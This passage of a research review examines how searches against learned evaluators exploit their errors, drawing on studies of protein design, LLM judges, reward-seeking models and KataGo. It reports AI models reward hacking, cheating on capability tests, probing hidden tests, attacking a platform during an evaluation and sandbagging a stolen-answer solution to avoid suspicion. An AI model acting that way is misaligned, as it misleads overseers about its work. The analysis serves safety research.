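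AlphaFold2 also helped choose the second batch, but it compared only 24 to 48 sequences per shape, whereas the original search had made hundreds of evaluations. The new designs also had to meet a slightly higher confidence threshold. The improvement therefore reflects some mixture of weaker selection pressure, a stricter filter and a better proposal distribution. A later paper, *AlphaDesign*, also combines an evolutionary search against AlphaFold with a network that rewrites the sequences, and it calls the rewriting step crucial.

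### Whether ordinary outputs are safe

ProteinMPNN helped by keeping the sequences close to those of real proteins, and other researchers have proposed similar safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues suggested discounting a classifier's confidence in images that are unlikely to occur. Retraining on the fooling images helped their ImageNet network but not their digit classifier. Janner and colleagues draw whole plans from a model of past trajectories and only adjust them slightly toward high reward. Boney and colleagues subtract a penalty for unfamiliar plans. In the running-robot task, the penalty raised a gradient-free planner's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, though results varied by about 3,000. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it.

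Best-of-n has some of this protection built in, enough to exclude gibberish like that in the attack by Zhang and colleagues. The protection weakens when a search builds on its own results. If a planner keeps the best tenth of its candidates 30 times in a row, it can make a plan up to 10^30 times as likely as it was at the start, so a plan's rarity under the starting distribution hardly matters. Developers can also weaken the protection before any search begins by training the agent's model against a similar evaluator, because the model's ordinary outputs may then include many that the evaluator overrates.

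Some errors remain even when the search is strictly limited to familiar actions. Tian and colleagues restricted every action to the range that occurred in the training data. In the two-room task, the final plan then lost 37% of solved problems, down from 52%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because most of the harmful plans combined normal actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. For 95% of the failed plans in the cube task, and all but one in the two-room task, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be, so a filter for strange-looking predictions would have missed them.

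Checking each plan against the states predicted for it worked better. A small network inferred which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalized plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. In the two-room task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

A learned evaluator can also overrate an output whose sentences all read normally. In *ScalePRM* (2025), language models trained on a reward model's scores learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model gave the whole response a perfect score, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero. *VeriGate* (2026) describes another model trained on process rewards, which produced a well-structured solution that scored highly despite a fundamental error in its reasoning. Both results come from training, so they don't show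 how often a test-time search would find such outputs.

On hard problems, most of a model's ordinary outputs are wrong. Suppose that an evaluator accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones, and that the agent returns one of the accepted solutions at random. If half of the model's attempts are correct, about 5% of the returned solutions are wrong. If only 4% of its attempts are correct, about 55% of the returned solutions are wrong. These wrong solutions are ordinary outputs of the model, so staying closer to its ordinary outputs wouldn't help.

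Staying close to familiar examples can also make a search miss very good answers, because these may be unusual. The protein designers partly avoided this problem by requiring only the sequences, not the shapes, to be ordinary. The shapes were often new, and 29% of the assemblies fell below the usual threshold for sharing a fold with any known structure. But this leaves the search free to exploit the evaluator's errors about shapes. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes a later search against AlphaFold2, in which one family of designs failed in the laboratory despite high confidence scores. The paper suggests that no sequence could have produced those shapes. The search had found them unusually fast, sometimes within five generations, which had at first looked promising.

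## Whether the searcher has to intend to fool the evaluator

Someone who attacks an image classifier wants it to fail. The researchers who searched against AlphaFold2 wanted proteins that would work in the laboratory, but their search still returned sequences that worked only in AlphaFold2's predictions. Wanting outputs that really work protects an agent only if it changes which output the agent picks.

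### Three searchers

An output's score is its true quality plus an error, which is positive if the evaluator overrates the output:

score = true quality + error

An adversary looks for the evaluator's largest error, while an optimizer looks for the highest score, whatever produces it. An honest proposer looks for the highest true quality, using the score and anything else it knows as evidence.

Suppose an agent writes four answers to each of two problems, and the evaluator makes the same four errors on each set. The answers to problem 1 differ a lot in quality, while those to problem 2 are almost equally good.

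| Answer | Error | Quality, problem 1 | Score, problem 1 | Quality, problem 2 | Score, problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | −1 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| C | +1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | +3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

On problem 1, the optimizer picks B, the best answer, and the adversary picks D, the most overrated one. On problem 2, both pick D, the worst answer. The optimizer follows the same rule both times, but on problem 2 the evaluator's errors vary more than the quality of the answers does, so the errors determine which answer scores highest.

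An honest proposer that knows only the scores, and has no reason to trust some less than others, picks the same answers as the optimizer. Its good intentions help only if it has more information. For example, if it knows that the evaluator tends to overrate answers written like D by about 2 points, it will pick C on problem 2, which is better than D but still not the best answer.

If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the error's share of the winner's lead over an average output is, on average, the variance of the errors divided by the sum of the two variances. That share is 80% when errors spread twice as widely as quality and 20% when they spread half as widely. With only two candidates, the optimizer and the adversary pick the same one 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, compared with 50% if their choices were unrelated.

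In the standard image attack, the correct label stays fixed, so raising the score of a wrong label increases the classifier's error, whatever the attacker intends. An agent is in much the same position on a problem it can't solve. All its answers are wrong, so differences in their scores mostly reflect the evaluator's mistakes.

Search length can also matter, because heavy-tailed errors dominate only among extreme scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, higher scores even go with lower quality among the top outputs. An optimizer that chooses well among ten drafts could then choose much as an adversary would among ten million.

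### Which variants of Goodhart's law need a second agent

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection to the goal.

| Variant | What goes wrong | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high value also selects for noise | Selection |
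| Extremal | Selection reaches cases in which the usual relationship no longer holds | Selection |
| Causal | The person using the measure intervenes, and this changes how the measure relates to the goal | An intervention |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with different goals, undermines the measure | A second agent |

Only the adversarial variant requires a second agent. The regressional variant is the optimizer's curse, and no inexact measure can avoid it. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal variant with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger. Best-of-n only selects among samples, so both of these variants can occur without anyone wanting the evaluator to fail.

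Iterative refinement also intervenes, because it changes a draft to raise the score. Gao and colleagues give the example of answers that are longer and better because they are more informative. An agent that picks the longest of several ordinary drafts will tend to get an informative one. If it instead pads a draft, the answer gets longer without becoming more informative. An evaluator that rewards length may therefore work fairly well for best-of-n and badly for refinement, even though the agent isn't trying to deceive it in either case.

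Even the adversarial variant doesn't always involve an agent that wants the evaluator to be wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects", named after a story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the reward. The breeders had no interest in misleading anyone. A developer who trains a model on an evaluator's score creates a similar incentive, and the trained model may itself be an optimizer. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists accidental steering and coordination failures, as well as direct hacking, among the problems that several agents can cause.

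A real adversary can exploit a selection step that someone else carries out. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent acts first, knowing which measure the developer will later select on. Suppose an evaluator gives 2 undeserved points to reports with many tables, and an agent secretly favors a certain supplier. The agent puts many tables into every report that recommends this supplier and none into the others. A developer who picks the highest-scoring report will usually pick one that recommends the favored supplier, even though the evaluator's score doesn't depend on the supplier. So the intent of the model that writes the candidates can matter even when a simple program chooses among them.

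The over-optimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured probably don't cover searchers that intend to fool the evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their formulas for the curves might not hold for models that can.

### Selection and persuasion

Reddy and Karmakar ran a simple optimizer on their artificial programming tasks. At each step, it tried 16 small changes to a program and moved to the highest-scoring version. True quality reached 0.869 after 250 steps when the score came from running the program, but the search got stuck within about 15 steps, at a quality of 0.178, when the score came from a learned evaluator. Reddy and Karmakar call this search an adversary, but it only selected for higher scores and followed the same procedure in both cases.

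Reddy and Karmakar also compared selection with deliberate persuasion, using real language models as frozen judges. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 32 to 48 solutions to each of a set of short Python problems. Two judges, Haiku 4.5 itself and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the code without running it. The researchers then ran each solution on its problem's tests and used the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, as its true quality.

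To test persuasion, Reddy and Karmakar instructed a model to write subtly wrong code that the weaker judge would overrate. The judge instead scored this code, on average, 0.209 below the results from executing it. But most of the code worked. Its average result was 0.839, about the same as for honest solutions, so the experiment can't show whether the judge would have accepted convincing but wrong code. Reddy and Karmakar acknowledge that this made the test invalid.

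In another test, the model saw the judge's score after each of four revisions and had a reason to use that feedback. Its revisions lowered the judge's score from 0.679 to 0.567 and the result of running the code from 0.878 to 0.733.

To test selection, Reddy and Karmakar took 32 honest solutions to each problem and picked the one whose judge score most exceeded its executed result. The gap was 0.527 with the weaker judge and 0.631 with the stronger one. With the weaker judge, 13% of the usable problems had a solution that scored at least 0.8 although its result was 0.2 or lower. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the pressure on such judges comes from selection rather than persuasion.

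This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Finding the solution with the largest gap requires execution results, which an agent that relies on a judge doesn't have. Reddy and Karmakar compared two adversaries, one that wrote its own code and one that picked from honest code. An optimizer would have picked the solution with the highest score, which was often a good one. In a related experiment on 40 problems, the judge's top choice passed every test on 34.

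The best-of-n results show a milder problem. On one set of problems, the weaker judge's picks achieved 83.5% of what choosing by execution would have achieved when there were two solutions to choose from, and 72.9% when there were 32. The stronger judge's share fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, which could be chance. A falling share doesn't mean that the chosen code got worse, because the best solution in a larger set is usually better.

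The experiment shows that honest sampling can produce badly overrated outputs, as premises 1 and 4 require. But the study was small, and all the models came from one company. Most of the problems were also easy for them. Every solution did equally well on half of the problems in one collection and 89% in the other, and excluding those left 60 and 18 problems. A more capable model with a better understanding of the judge might also have been much more persuasive.

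### What intent adds

An optimizer that knows nothing about the evaluator has to find the evaluator's errors by submitting outputs and reading the scores. An adversary that knows how the evaluator works can predict many of the scores, concentrate its attempts where the evaluator is weak, and, before submitting anything, prepare an output that the evaluator will overrate.

Limiting the search gives less protection when the agent intends to fool the evaluator. In the earlier worked example, best-of-n with 16 draws returned one of the rare flawed outputs about 1.6% of the time. If an agent deliberately writes such outputs 5% of the time, the figure rises to 56%. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of 1,000 outputs would almost certainly return one, because there would be about 50 of them and only ten places in the top 1%.

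An agent's intent to fool the evaluator changes which outputs it is likely to propose, but doesn't change the selection pressure. An agent that submits a single prepared output exerts no selection pressure.

Understanding the evaluator can also get an agent past points where an ordinary search gets stuck. An agent that knows why an exploit works can make two changes at once, even if either one alone would lower the score.

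But intending to fool the evaluator adds little without the ability to do it, as the failed persuasion test suggests. Serious failures can also happen without intent. The language model that learned to answer every problem with one empty sentence was not instructed to look for a flaw in its evaluator.

### Agents that reason about their graders

Some recent models do think about how their work will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores or monitors the model. The paper notes that a model can earn high rewards without any idea that a grader exists, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model is reward-seeking.

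To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a behavior the company's leadership dislikes, and the other learned the reverse. If the two copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader and the leadership are the likely cause. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt works less well, because a capable model may recognize the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

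Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training, all before any safety training. In one coding task, the model had to either break an explicit promise or leave the task unfinished. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late versions were also more likely to follow the grader on harmless matters of style, such as the type of quotation marks.

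Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. Training seems able to make a model that previously just scored well start aiming at the score. But Højmark and colleagues tested only certain kinds of task and did not measure whether such a model finds more of an evaluator's errors in a test-time search.

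A model's written reasoning gives more direct but incomplete evidence. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the model was apparently using that representation to score well.

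Thinking about a grader doesn't necessarily lead to exploiting it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya found that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as its training went on. It did so even in a task where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed, and it increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Yet successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during this period. The model could also be wrong about what the grader would reward. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. A skeptical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show this kind of reasoning.

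Judging whether a score is valid doesn't require knowing what the model intended. NIST, the US standards agency, took this position in November 2025. Its guidance treats a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that. NIST's examples include coding agents that found later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. It also cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks, in which more capable models generally cheated more.

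Cheating can make a capability measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

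| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The model exploited flaws in the test environment and used forbidden strategies. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, which goes beyond picking the best of several honest attempts. METR cautions that how prompts and tasks are worded can also affect how often a model cheats. These tasks used test programs rather than learned evaluators, so the results show what an agent may do to get a high score, but not how easily it could fool a reward model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation.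 Their most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

An agent that can predict how its evaluators will react may even accept a lower score to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An optimizer that only maximized its score would have submitted the perfect solution, and a developer who investigates implausibly high scores might have caught the cheating.

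## Agents that use their own judgment as the evaluator

Reward models, test programs and AlphaFold2 are separate from the agent whose outputs they score. An agent can also score its own plans, either with a value function learned in training or by rereading its drafts and rating them. If it acts on the plan it rates highest, it is searching against its own judgment, which makes mistakes as any learned evaluator does. People disagree about whether a capable agent would look for those mistakes.

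### Using an evaluation and aiming at it

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Garrett Baker, in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), argue that whether an agent exploits its evaluator's errors depends on what the agent wants. They consider a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose a developer wants diamonds. The grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the developer trains the actor until it wants only high grades.

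Such an actor values a plan that earns its grade by producing diamonds no more than one that earns the same grade by confusing the grader. The number of diamonds anyone can make is limited, but the grader may overrate a plan by far more than that, so the plans with the highest grades are probably ones that confuse it. A better grader makes these plans harder to find, but the actor still searches for them. Turner and Baker therefore expect the design to fail with a very capable actor unless the grader is right about every plan the actor could propose. They expect this even for goals as simple as planting flowers, because the failure comes from the grader's mistakes, not the difficulty of the goal.

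An agent's search can exploit errors in its evaluator without the agent tampering with anything. The evaluator can be a calculation that the agent itself runs to score the futures it imagines.

They illustrate the point with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and in the other, about plans that she would judge to be hard work and good behavior. At first, both boys do their homework. But the second boy gradually learns how his mother judges. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that involves him, and the boy starts spending some of his work time near the teacher. Once he is clever enough, he finds that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million, when a good day at school gets an eight or a nine. The first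 boy may make mistakes too, but the scribbles don't tempt him, because making them isn't hard work.

The first boy still evaluates his plans if he thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. Turner and Baker object only to an agent whose main or only goal is the evaluation itself, such as a person who only wants to find the plan he would rate as most fun. They also don't object to grading an agent during training. Training on grades changes how an agent makes decisions but doesn't necessarily make it care about grades.

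An agent can't exploit a grader that gives full marks to one plan the developer has written out in detail and zero to everything else. But then the developer already knows what to do and has little use for the agent's search.

Wei Dai suggested another defense in a comment on the essay. One of the graders in the essay is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years studying each plan. Dai said that in their place he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI assistants before looking at the plan, and would then refuse to grade it if he still didn't feel safe. Turner replied that this fails too unless the whole procedure is perfectly robust. That is true for an agent that can search every possible plan, but a grader that often refuses could be good enough for a weaker agent.

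### Whether a planner attacks its own value function

The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, where a long exchange in 2023 went through the central question step by step. One side argued from the way developers build planning agents:

1. Training produces a value function that is right about ordinary outcomes but overrates some unusual ones.
2. A planner compares plans by the values it expects them to lead to.
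3. Some overrated outcomes have much higher values than any honest plan could reach.
4. A capable planner will find some of these outcomes, especially after deployment, when it meets situations that the developer never had a chance to correct.

On this view, the planner acts as an adversary, although nobody designed it to. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested fit this description well in some tasks but hardly at all in others, so premises 1 and 2 alone aren't enough to predict how much harm to expect.

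Opponents accepted the first premise but disputed the second. They argued that an intelligent agent uses planning as a tool and chooses what to plan for. It looks for a route to a bar or a strategy for getting promoted, and never for whatever would maximize the output of its value function. Its plans tend to score highly because it plans for things it values, but the planner isn't searching for high scores.

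This side also disputed the fourth premise, arguing that training strengthens the habits of thought that led to reward. If the agent never met a particular error in its value function, training never gave it a habit that leads to that error. The agent also knows from experience that some ways of planning are unreliable. A sensible person wouldn't pay someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible and then follow it, and a reflective agent would avoid searching for the plan its own evaluator rates highest for the same reason.

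The first side replied that this only moves the problem to another part of the agent. If the value function can't tell good plans from overrated ones, something else has to restrict which plans the planner considers. The agent learned those restrictions from the same limited experience as the value function, so there is no obvious reason for them to work better in new situations. Even if they rule out 995 of 1,000 overrated plans, a planner that is good at finding such plans could still find one of the remaining five.

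How the agent generates plans matters a great deal. The second side compared planning to drawing 10,000 images from a program that generates realistic faces and keeping the five that a face classifier rates highest. Those five would almost certainly be faces, whereas a search over all possible pixel values could end in noise that the classifier rates even higher. Best-of-n gets this protection from its proposal distribution.

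A comment on Turner and Baker's essay gives a formula that shows how the protection can fail. Suppose an agent chooses its probabilities so as to maximize the expected score minus the KL divergence from its usual distribution of plans. It will then pick each plan with a probability proportional to

(usual probability of the plan) × e^score.

Suppose ordinary plans score about 0 and one overrated plan has a usual probability of e^−20, or about two in a billion. The agent picks the overrated plan about 0.005% of the time if it scores 10, and more than 99.99% of the time if it scores 30. Staying close to familiar plans therefore protects only against errors of limited size. An agent that draws 10,000 plans and keeps the highest-scoring one is safer, because it has at most a 0.002% chance of returning the overrated plan, whatever that plan scores.

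### Diamonds and liemonds

The two sides illustrated their disagreement with an imagined agent that has learned to value diamonds. Its value function also gives full credit for "liemonds", an invented material that isn't diamond and the developer doesn't want. Liemonds are much easier to make in large quantities, so an agent that makes them can reach a far higher total value than one that makes diamonds.

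According to the second side, the agent would have no reason to make liemonds. It wants diamonds, so it studies geology, asks jewelers and reads about how diamonds form, which leads it to diamonds. Liemonds require a different process, which nobody discovers by accident while trying to make diamonds. The agent would gladly accept a liemond if someone handed it one, but it wouldn't seek one out. Every real diamond it finds also sharpens its idea of a diamond.

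The first side argues that this underestimates the agent. An intelligent agent compares many plans, including ones unlike anything it has done before, and reasoning about easier ways to make diamonds could readily lead it to liemonds. The agent wouldn't see this as exploiting a flaw. Similarly, a person who cares about saving lives and has only ever dealt with living human bodies might decide that copying people's minds into a pleasant computer simulation would save lives too, and might work hard to bring it about. The person would simply think this was a good idea, even though a world without genes is an absurd result by the standard of evolution, which shaped that concern for others.

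Both sides accept that an agent is optimizing its value function if it runs a tree search and always takes the action with the highest expected value. They disagree about whether capable agents will work like that. The first side expects that something in a capable agent will play the role of a value function and that a general-purpose search will maximize it, whatever the developer calls the parts. The second side expects the value function to be one of many influences on what the agent thinks about next.

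Other critics think the distinction between using an evaluation and aiming at it matters less than either side supposes. Suppose the developer sometimes rewards the agent by mistake for a piece of clear quartz or a photograph of a diamond. The agent may then come to care directly about quartz or photographs, and it will pursue them with all its ability. The developer gets no more diamonds than before, even though the agent isn't fooling any grader. The defenders' best reply is that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones will both make diamonds, whereas a single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin an agent that cares only about its grade. This reply is plausible when the error is about color, but much less so when the agent has come to value photographs.

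An experiment could test the two main positions against each other. Researchers could give an agent's learned evaluator a known flaw, let the agent plan freely, and measure how often its final choice exploits the flaw as they give it more time to think. People who hold the first position should expect that rate to climb far above the rate in the agent's first drafts, while people who hold the second should expect it to stay close to the first-draft rate if training did not reward the exploit. The researchers could then tell the agent about the flaw. An agent that aims for a high evaluation would use the information to raise its score, while an agent that wants what the evaluation is supposed to measure would discount the affected scores.

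The tests of o3 by Højmark and colleagues come close to this second step. They suggest that some training pushes models to aim at an outside grader's evaluation, but nobody knows yet whether it also pushes them to aim at their own judgment of their plans.

### Adversarial examples for human values

Both sides cite people as agents that plan without attacking their own values. Wei Dai doubts that people are a safe example. He has suggested that human values may have adversarial examples too, because people formed their values in a small range of situations and their judgments may be close to random outside that range.

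It is less obvious what counts as a mistake in an agent's own judgment than in a classifier's output. A classifier is wrong if it labels a cat as a toaster, but a person's values are the standard, so it seems odd to call them wrong. One answer is that a judgment is mistaken if the person would reject it after enough time to think and discuss it with well-meaning people. On that definition, a brilliant but bad argument that leads someone to join a cult is something like an adversarial example.

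A common reply is that people can tell when their judgment is unreliable. When their quick intuitions disagree with their slower explicit reasoning, they feel confused and become careful. Explicit reasoning has also worked in settings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data.

Dai agrees that this gives some protection, but he doubts that it would hold against a stronger search than other humans can manage. Intuition and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, as when people argue themselves into what they already want to believe. An agent that notices its confusion also still has to decide what to do about it, and one that stops whenever it is unsure may get little done. Some errors don't feel strange. Most of the failed plans that Tian and colleagues examined came with ordinary-looking predictions,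 so an agent that grew cautious only about strange ones would have carried on.

Turner gave a different answer in the comments on the essay. He said he usually considers at most three plans at a time, and that most of the work goes into habits that suggest sensible plans. He thought people who fall for dangerous ideas have mostly met someone who designed those ideas to persuade them. Dai replied that people also produce bad ideologies themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI that matched the abilities of a whole society might have to search as much as a society does.

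Suppose an agent overrates one plan in 10,000 so badly that it will choose that plan over any alternative. If it considers three plans, it has a 0.03% chance of choosing such a plan. If it considers 10,000, the chance is 63%. But an agent that considers only three plans per decision still has a 95% chance of making the mistake at least once in 10,000 decisions. Considering few plans makes each decision much safer, but that may not be enough if a single bad decision can do lasting harm.

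Turner wrote that the examples of religions had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but he didn't think this affected his main point about agents that aim at a grade.

### KataGo's own search and an outside opponent

KataGo searches with its own neural network as the evaluator, so it is close to the kind of agent the first side in the exchange had in mind. It plays better the longer it searches. If its search mainly found the network's errors, more searching would make it play worse.

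Part of the reason is that the search also considers the opponent's replies. Suppose the network gives KataGo an 80% chance of winning after a certain move, but the opponent has a reply that reduces it to 30%. Once the search finds that reply, KataGo drops the move. The search therefore tests the network's estimates as well as maximizing them. The rules of Go also help, because they determine who won a finished game. During training, KataGo played against itself, and the results of those games corrected the network without relying on anyone's judgment.

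Neither of these safeguards involves reflection, since KataGo has no way to represent its network's weaknesses or to choose a planning method that avoids them. Its success therefore counts against a strong version of the first side's argument, in which any search against a learned value function ends up exploiting that function's errors, but it isn't evidence for the second side's explanation.

The opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo shows how large the remaining errors were. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that this opponent won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. The core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained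 to resist the attack.

If KataGo's own search had often led it into these positions during training, the lost games would have exposed the errors, and training would probably have reduced them. Apparently this seldom happened. This supports the second side's claim that an agent can have serious errors in its judgment without being drawn to them, but the claim leaves out that others can lead the agent to those errors. KataGo was playing to win, yet another player led it toward positions it misjudged, and it couldn't detect its errors. Someone else may also steer the plans of an agent that reads web pages or negotiates with other agents.

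### Models that judge their own drafts

No set of rules determines whether an essay is good, so a language model revising one can easily have only its own judgment to rely on. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied this situation at test time, using one language model in two roles with different prompts. The generator wrote and revised an essay, and the evaluator scored each version and gave feedback.

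The researchers also collected scores from people, and defined reward hacking as a significant divergence between these scores and the model's. The people had the same grading criteria as the model, so a divergence can't simply mean that they were looking for different things. Reward hacking arose spontaneously.

When the same model writes and judges drafts, it can miss mistakes that a separate judge would catch. Suppose one draft in ten contains a mistake and a separate judge misses a fifth of all mistakes. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the writer's mistakes, 2% of drafts are wrong and still pass. But if the mistakes come from errors in what the model learned, and the same model judges the drafts, up to 10% could be wrong and still pass. Repeated revision makes this worse if it corrects only the mistakes the model can detect, because the score rises while the others remain.

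Self-refinement can lower both the judge's score and the quality of the code, as it did in Reddy and Karmakar's revision test.

### A stress test of an agent's own verifier

Sometimes an agent can check its judgment by experiment. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an agent that designs small machine-learning systems. For each design, a language model chooses the data features, model type and settings, and explains its choices. A program then tests the explanation. If the agent claims that a customer's age is important, the program removes age from the data, retrains the system and measures how much accuracy falls.

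The verifier's score is the average fall in accuracy when each claim is contradicted, counting any rise as zero. An agent can game this score even though the verifier isn't a learned evaluator. Suppose an agent makes eight claims, and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points when any one of four is contradicted but doesn't change for the other four. The score is 1 percentage point. If the agent deletes the four claims that don't affect accuracy, the score doubles, although the design hasn't changed and the explanation is shorter.

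Lee and colleagues first asked whether the verifier had any influence on the agent's search. The search maximized accuracy plus λ times the verifier's score. They defined a pressure ratio:

ρ = (average of λ × verifier score) / (standard deviation of accuracy across the designs tried).

For example, if λ is 0.05, the verifier's score averages 0.04, and accuracy typically varies by 0.02 between designs, then ρ is 0.1. The verifier's contribution is then a tenth of the typical difference in accuracy, so it will seldom change which design scores highest.

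In the agent's original configuration, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089 on the six tasks, partly because a rule reduced λ when accuracy was low. On a credit-scoring task, the rule cut λ to about a third of the value the developers had set. The developers would have learned almost nothing from seeing no gaming in this configuration, because the agent had so little to gain from it. The ratio doesn't capture all of the verifier's influence, because the agent also used the verifier to choose between designs of nearly equal accuracy. This changed the final choice in 5 of 18 runs.

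In this configuration, adding the verifier to the objective coincided with a drop in accuracy from 79.4% to 67.5% on a task that involved classifying product descriptions. The explanations also did worse on new data. Lee and colleagues call this their most direct evidence that such a verifier can backfire. But this task had the lowest pressure ratio, so it is hard to see how adding the verifier to the objective could have done so much damage. With only three runs per condition, chance seems at least as likely a cause.

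They then raised λ until ρ reached about 42 on one task and 64 on another. At the two highest settings, the verifier changed which design the agent chose in more than 70% of runs, sometimes lowering accuracy on the data used for selection by as much as 19 percentage points. Yet the agent didn't make fewer claims. When the researchers explained the scoring rule to the model and told it to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks. So the agent could game the score this way, but it didn't find this strategy through its search.

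Lee and colleagues call this null result "largely structural". The agent saw its scores but no count of its claims, and it had at most 38 attempts to notice a connection between the two. The result fits the view that a search finds only the exploits its feedback leads it to, but it doesn't show that the verifier is robust. A longer search, or one in which the agent also saw the number of claims, might have found the trick.

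In the last test, the agent could query the verifier up to four times per design before committing to an explanation. Each query returned how much accuracy would fall without a given feature. An agent could use the results to understand its design better, or just to keep the claims that pass. Lee and colleagues checked the final explanations on held-out data that was not used in the search. The table shows the three tasks with the largest declines, without and with access to the verifier.

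| Task | Tested claims that passed | Held-out verifier score | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 40% → 50% | 0.034 → 0.016 | A scoring cap applied to all three final designs with access |
| Artificial data with 500 features | 50% → 51% | 0.188 → 0.095 | The same cap applied to two of the three final designs with access |
| Product descriptions | 54% → 49% | 0.069 → 0.024 | Results varied widely between runs |

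On credit scoring, the share of claims that passed rose while the held-out score halved, so a developer who looked only at the share that passed would have seen an improvement. We would expect this if the agent kept claims that passed partly by luck, which is the optimizer's curse applied to explanations.

But the scoring cap weakens this evidence more than Lee and colleagues suggest. For designs with ten or fewer features, the program counted any fall in accuracy above 0.02 as 0.02. In credit scoring, this cap applied to all the final designs with access to the verifier and to none of those without it. The designs with access therefore couldn't have had a held-out score above 0.02, however faithful their explanations were.

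On the artificial data, two of the three designs with access can have scored at most 0.02 each. If 0.095 is the plain average of the three, the third scored at least 0.245, above the 0.188 average without access. On the product descriptions, where the cap didn't apply, the held-out score fell by about two-thirds, but the share of claims that passed also fell slightly, so the agent wasn't clearly selecting claims that pass. Repeating the comparison without the cap would show whether access to the verifier made the explanations less faithful.

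## Evaluators that are retrained, combined or checked against outcomes

Attacks on image classifiers usually run against a model that never changes. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Adam Gleave compared the defender to a chess player with amnesia. An opponent who remembered their games and could keep playing would probably find a move that reliably got a terrible reply. An evaluator doesn't have to stay in that position, because its developer can retrain it on outputs it overrated, combine it with other evaluators, or check its choices against actual outcomes.

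### How much search happens between updates

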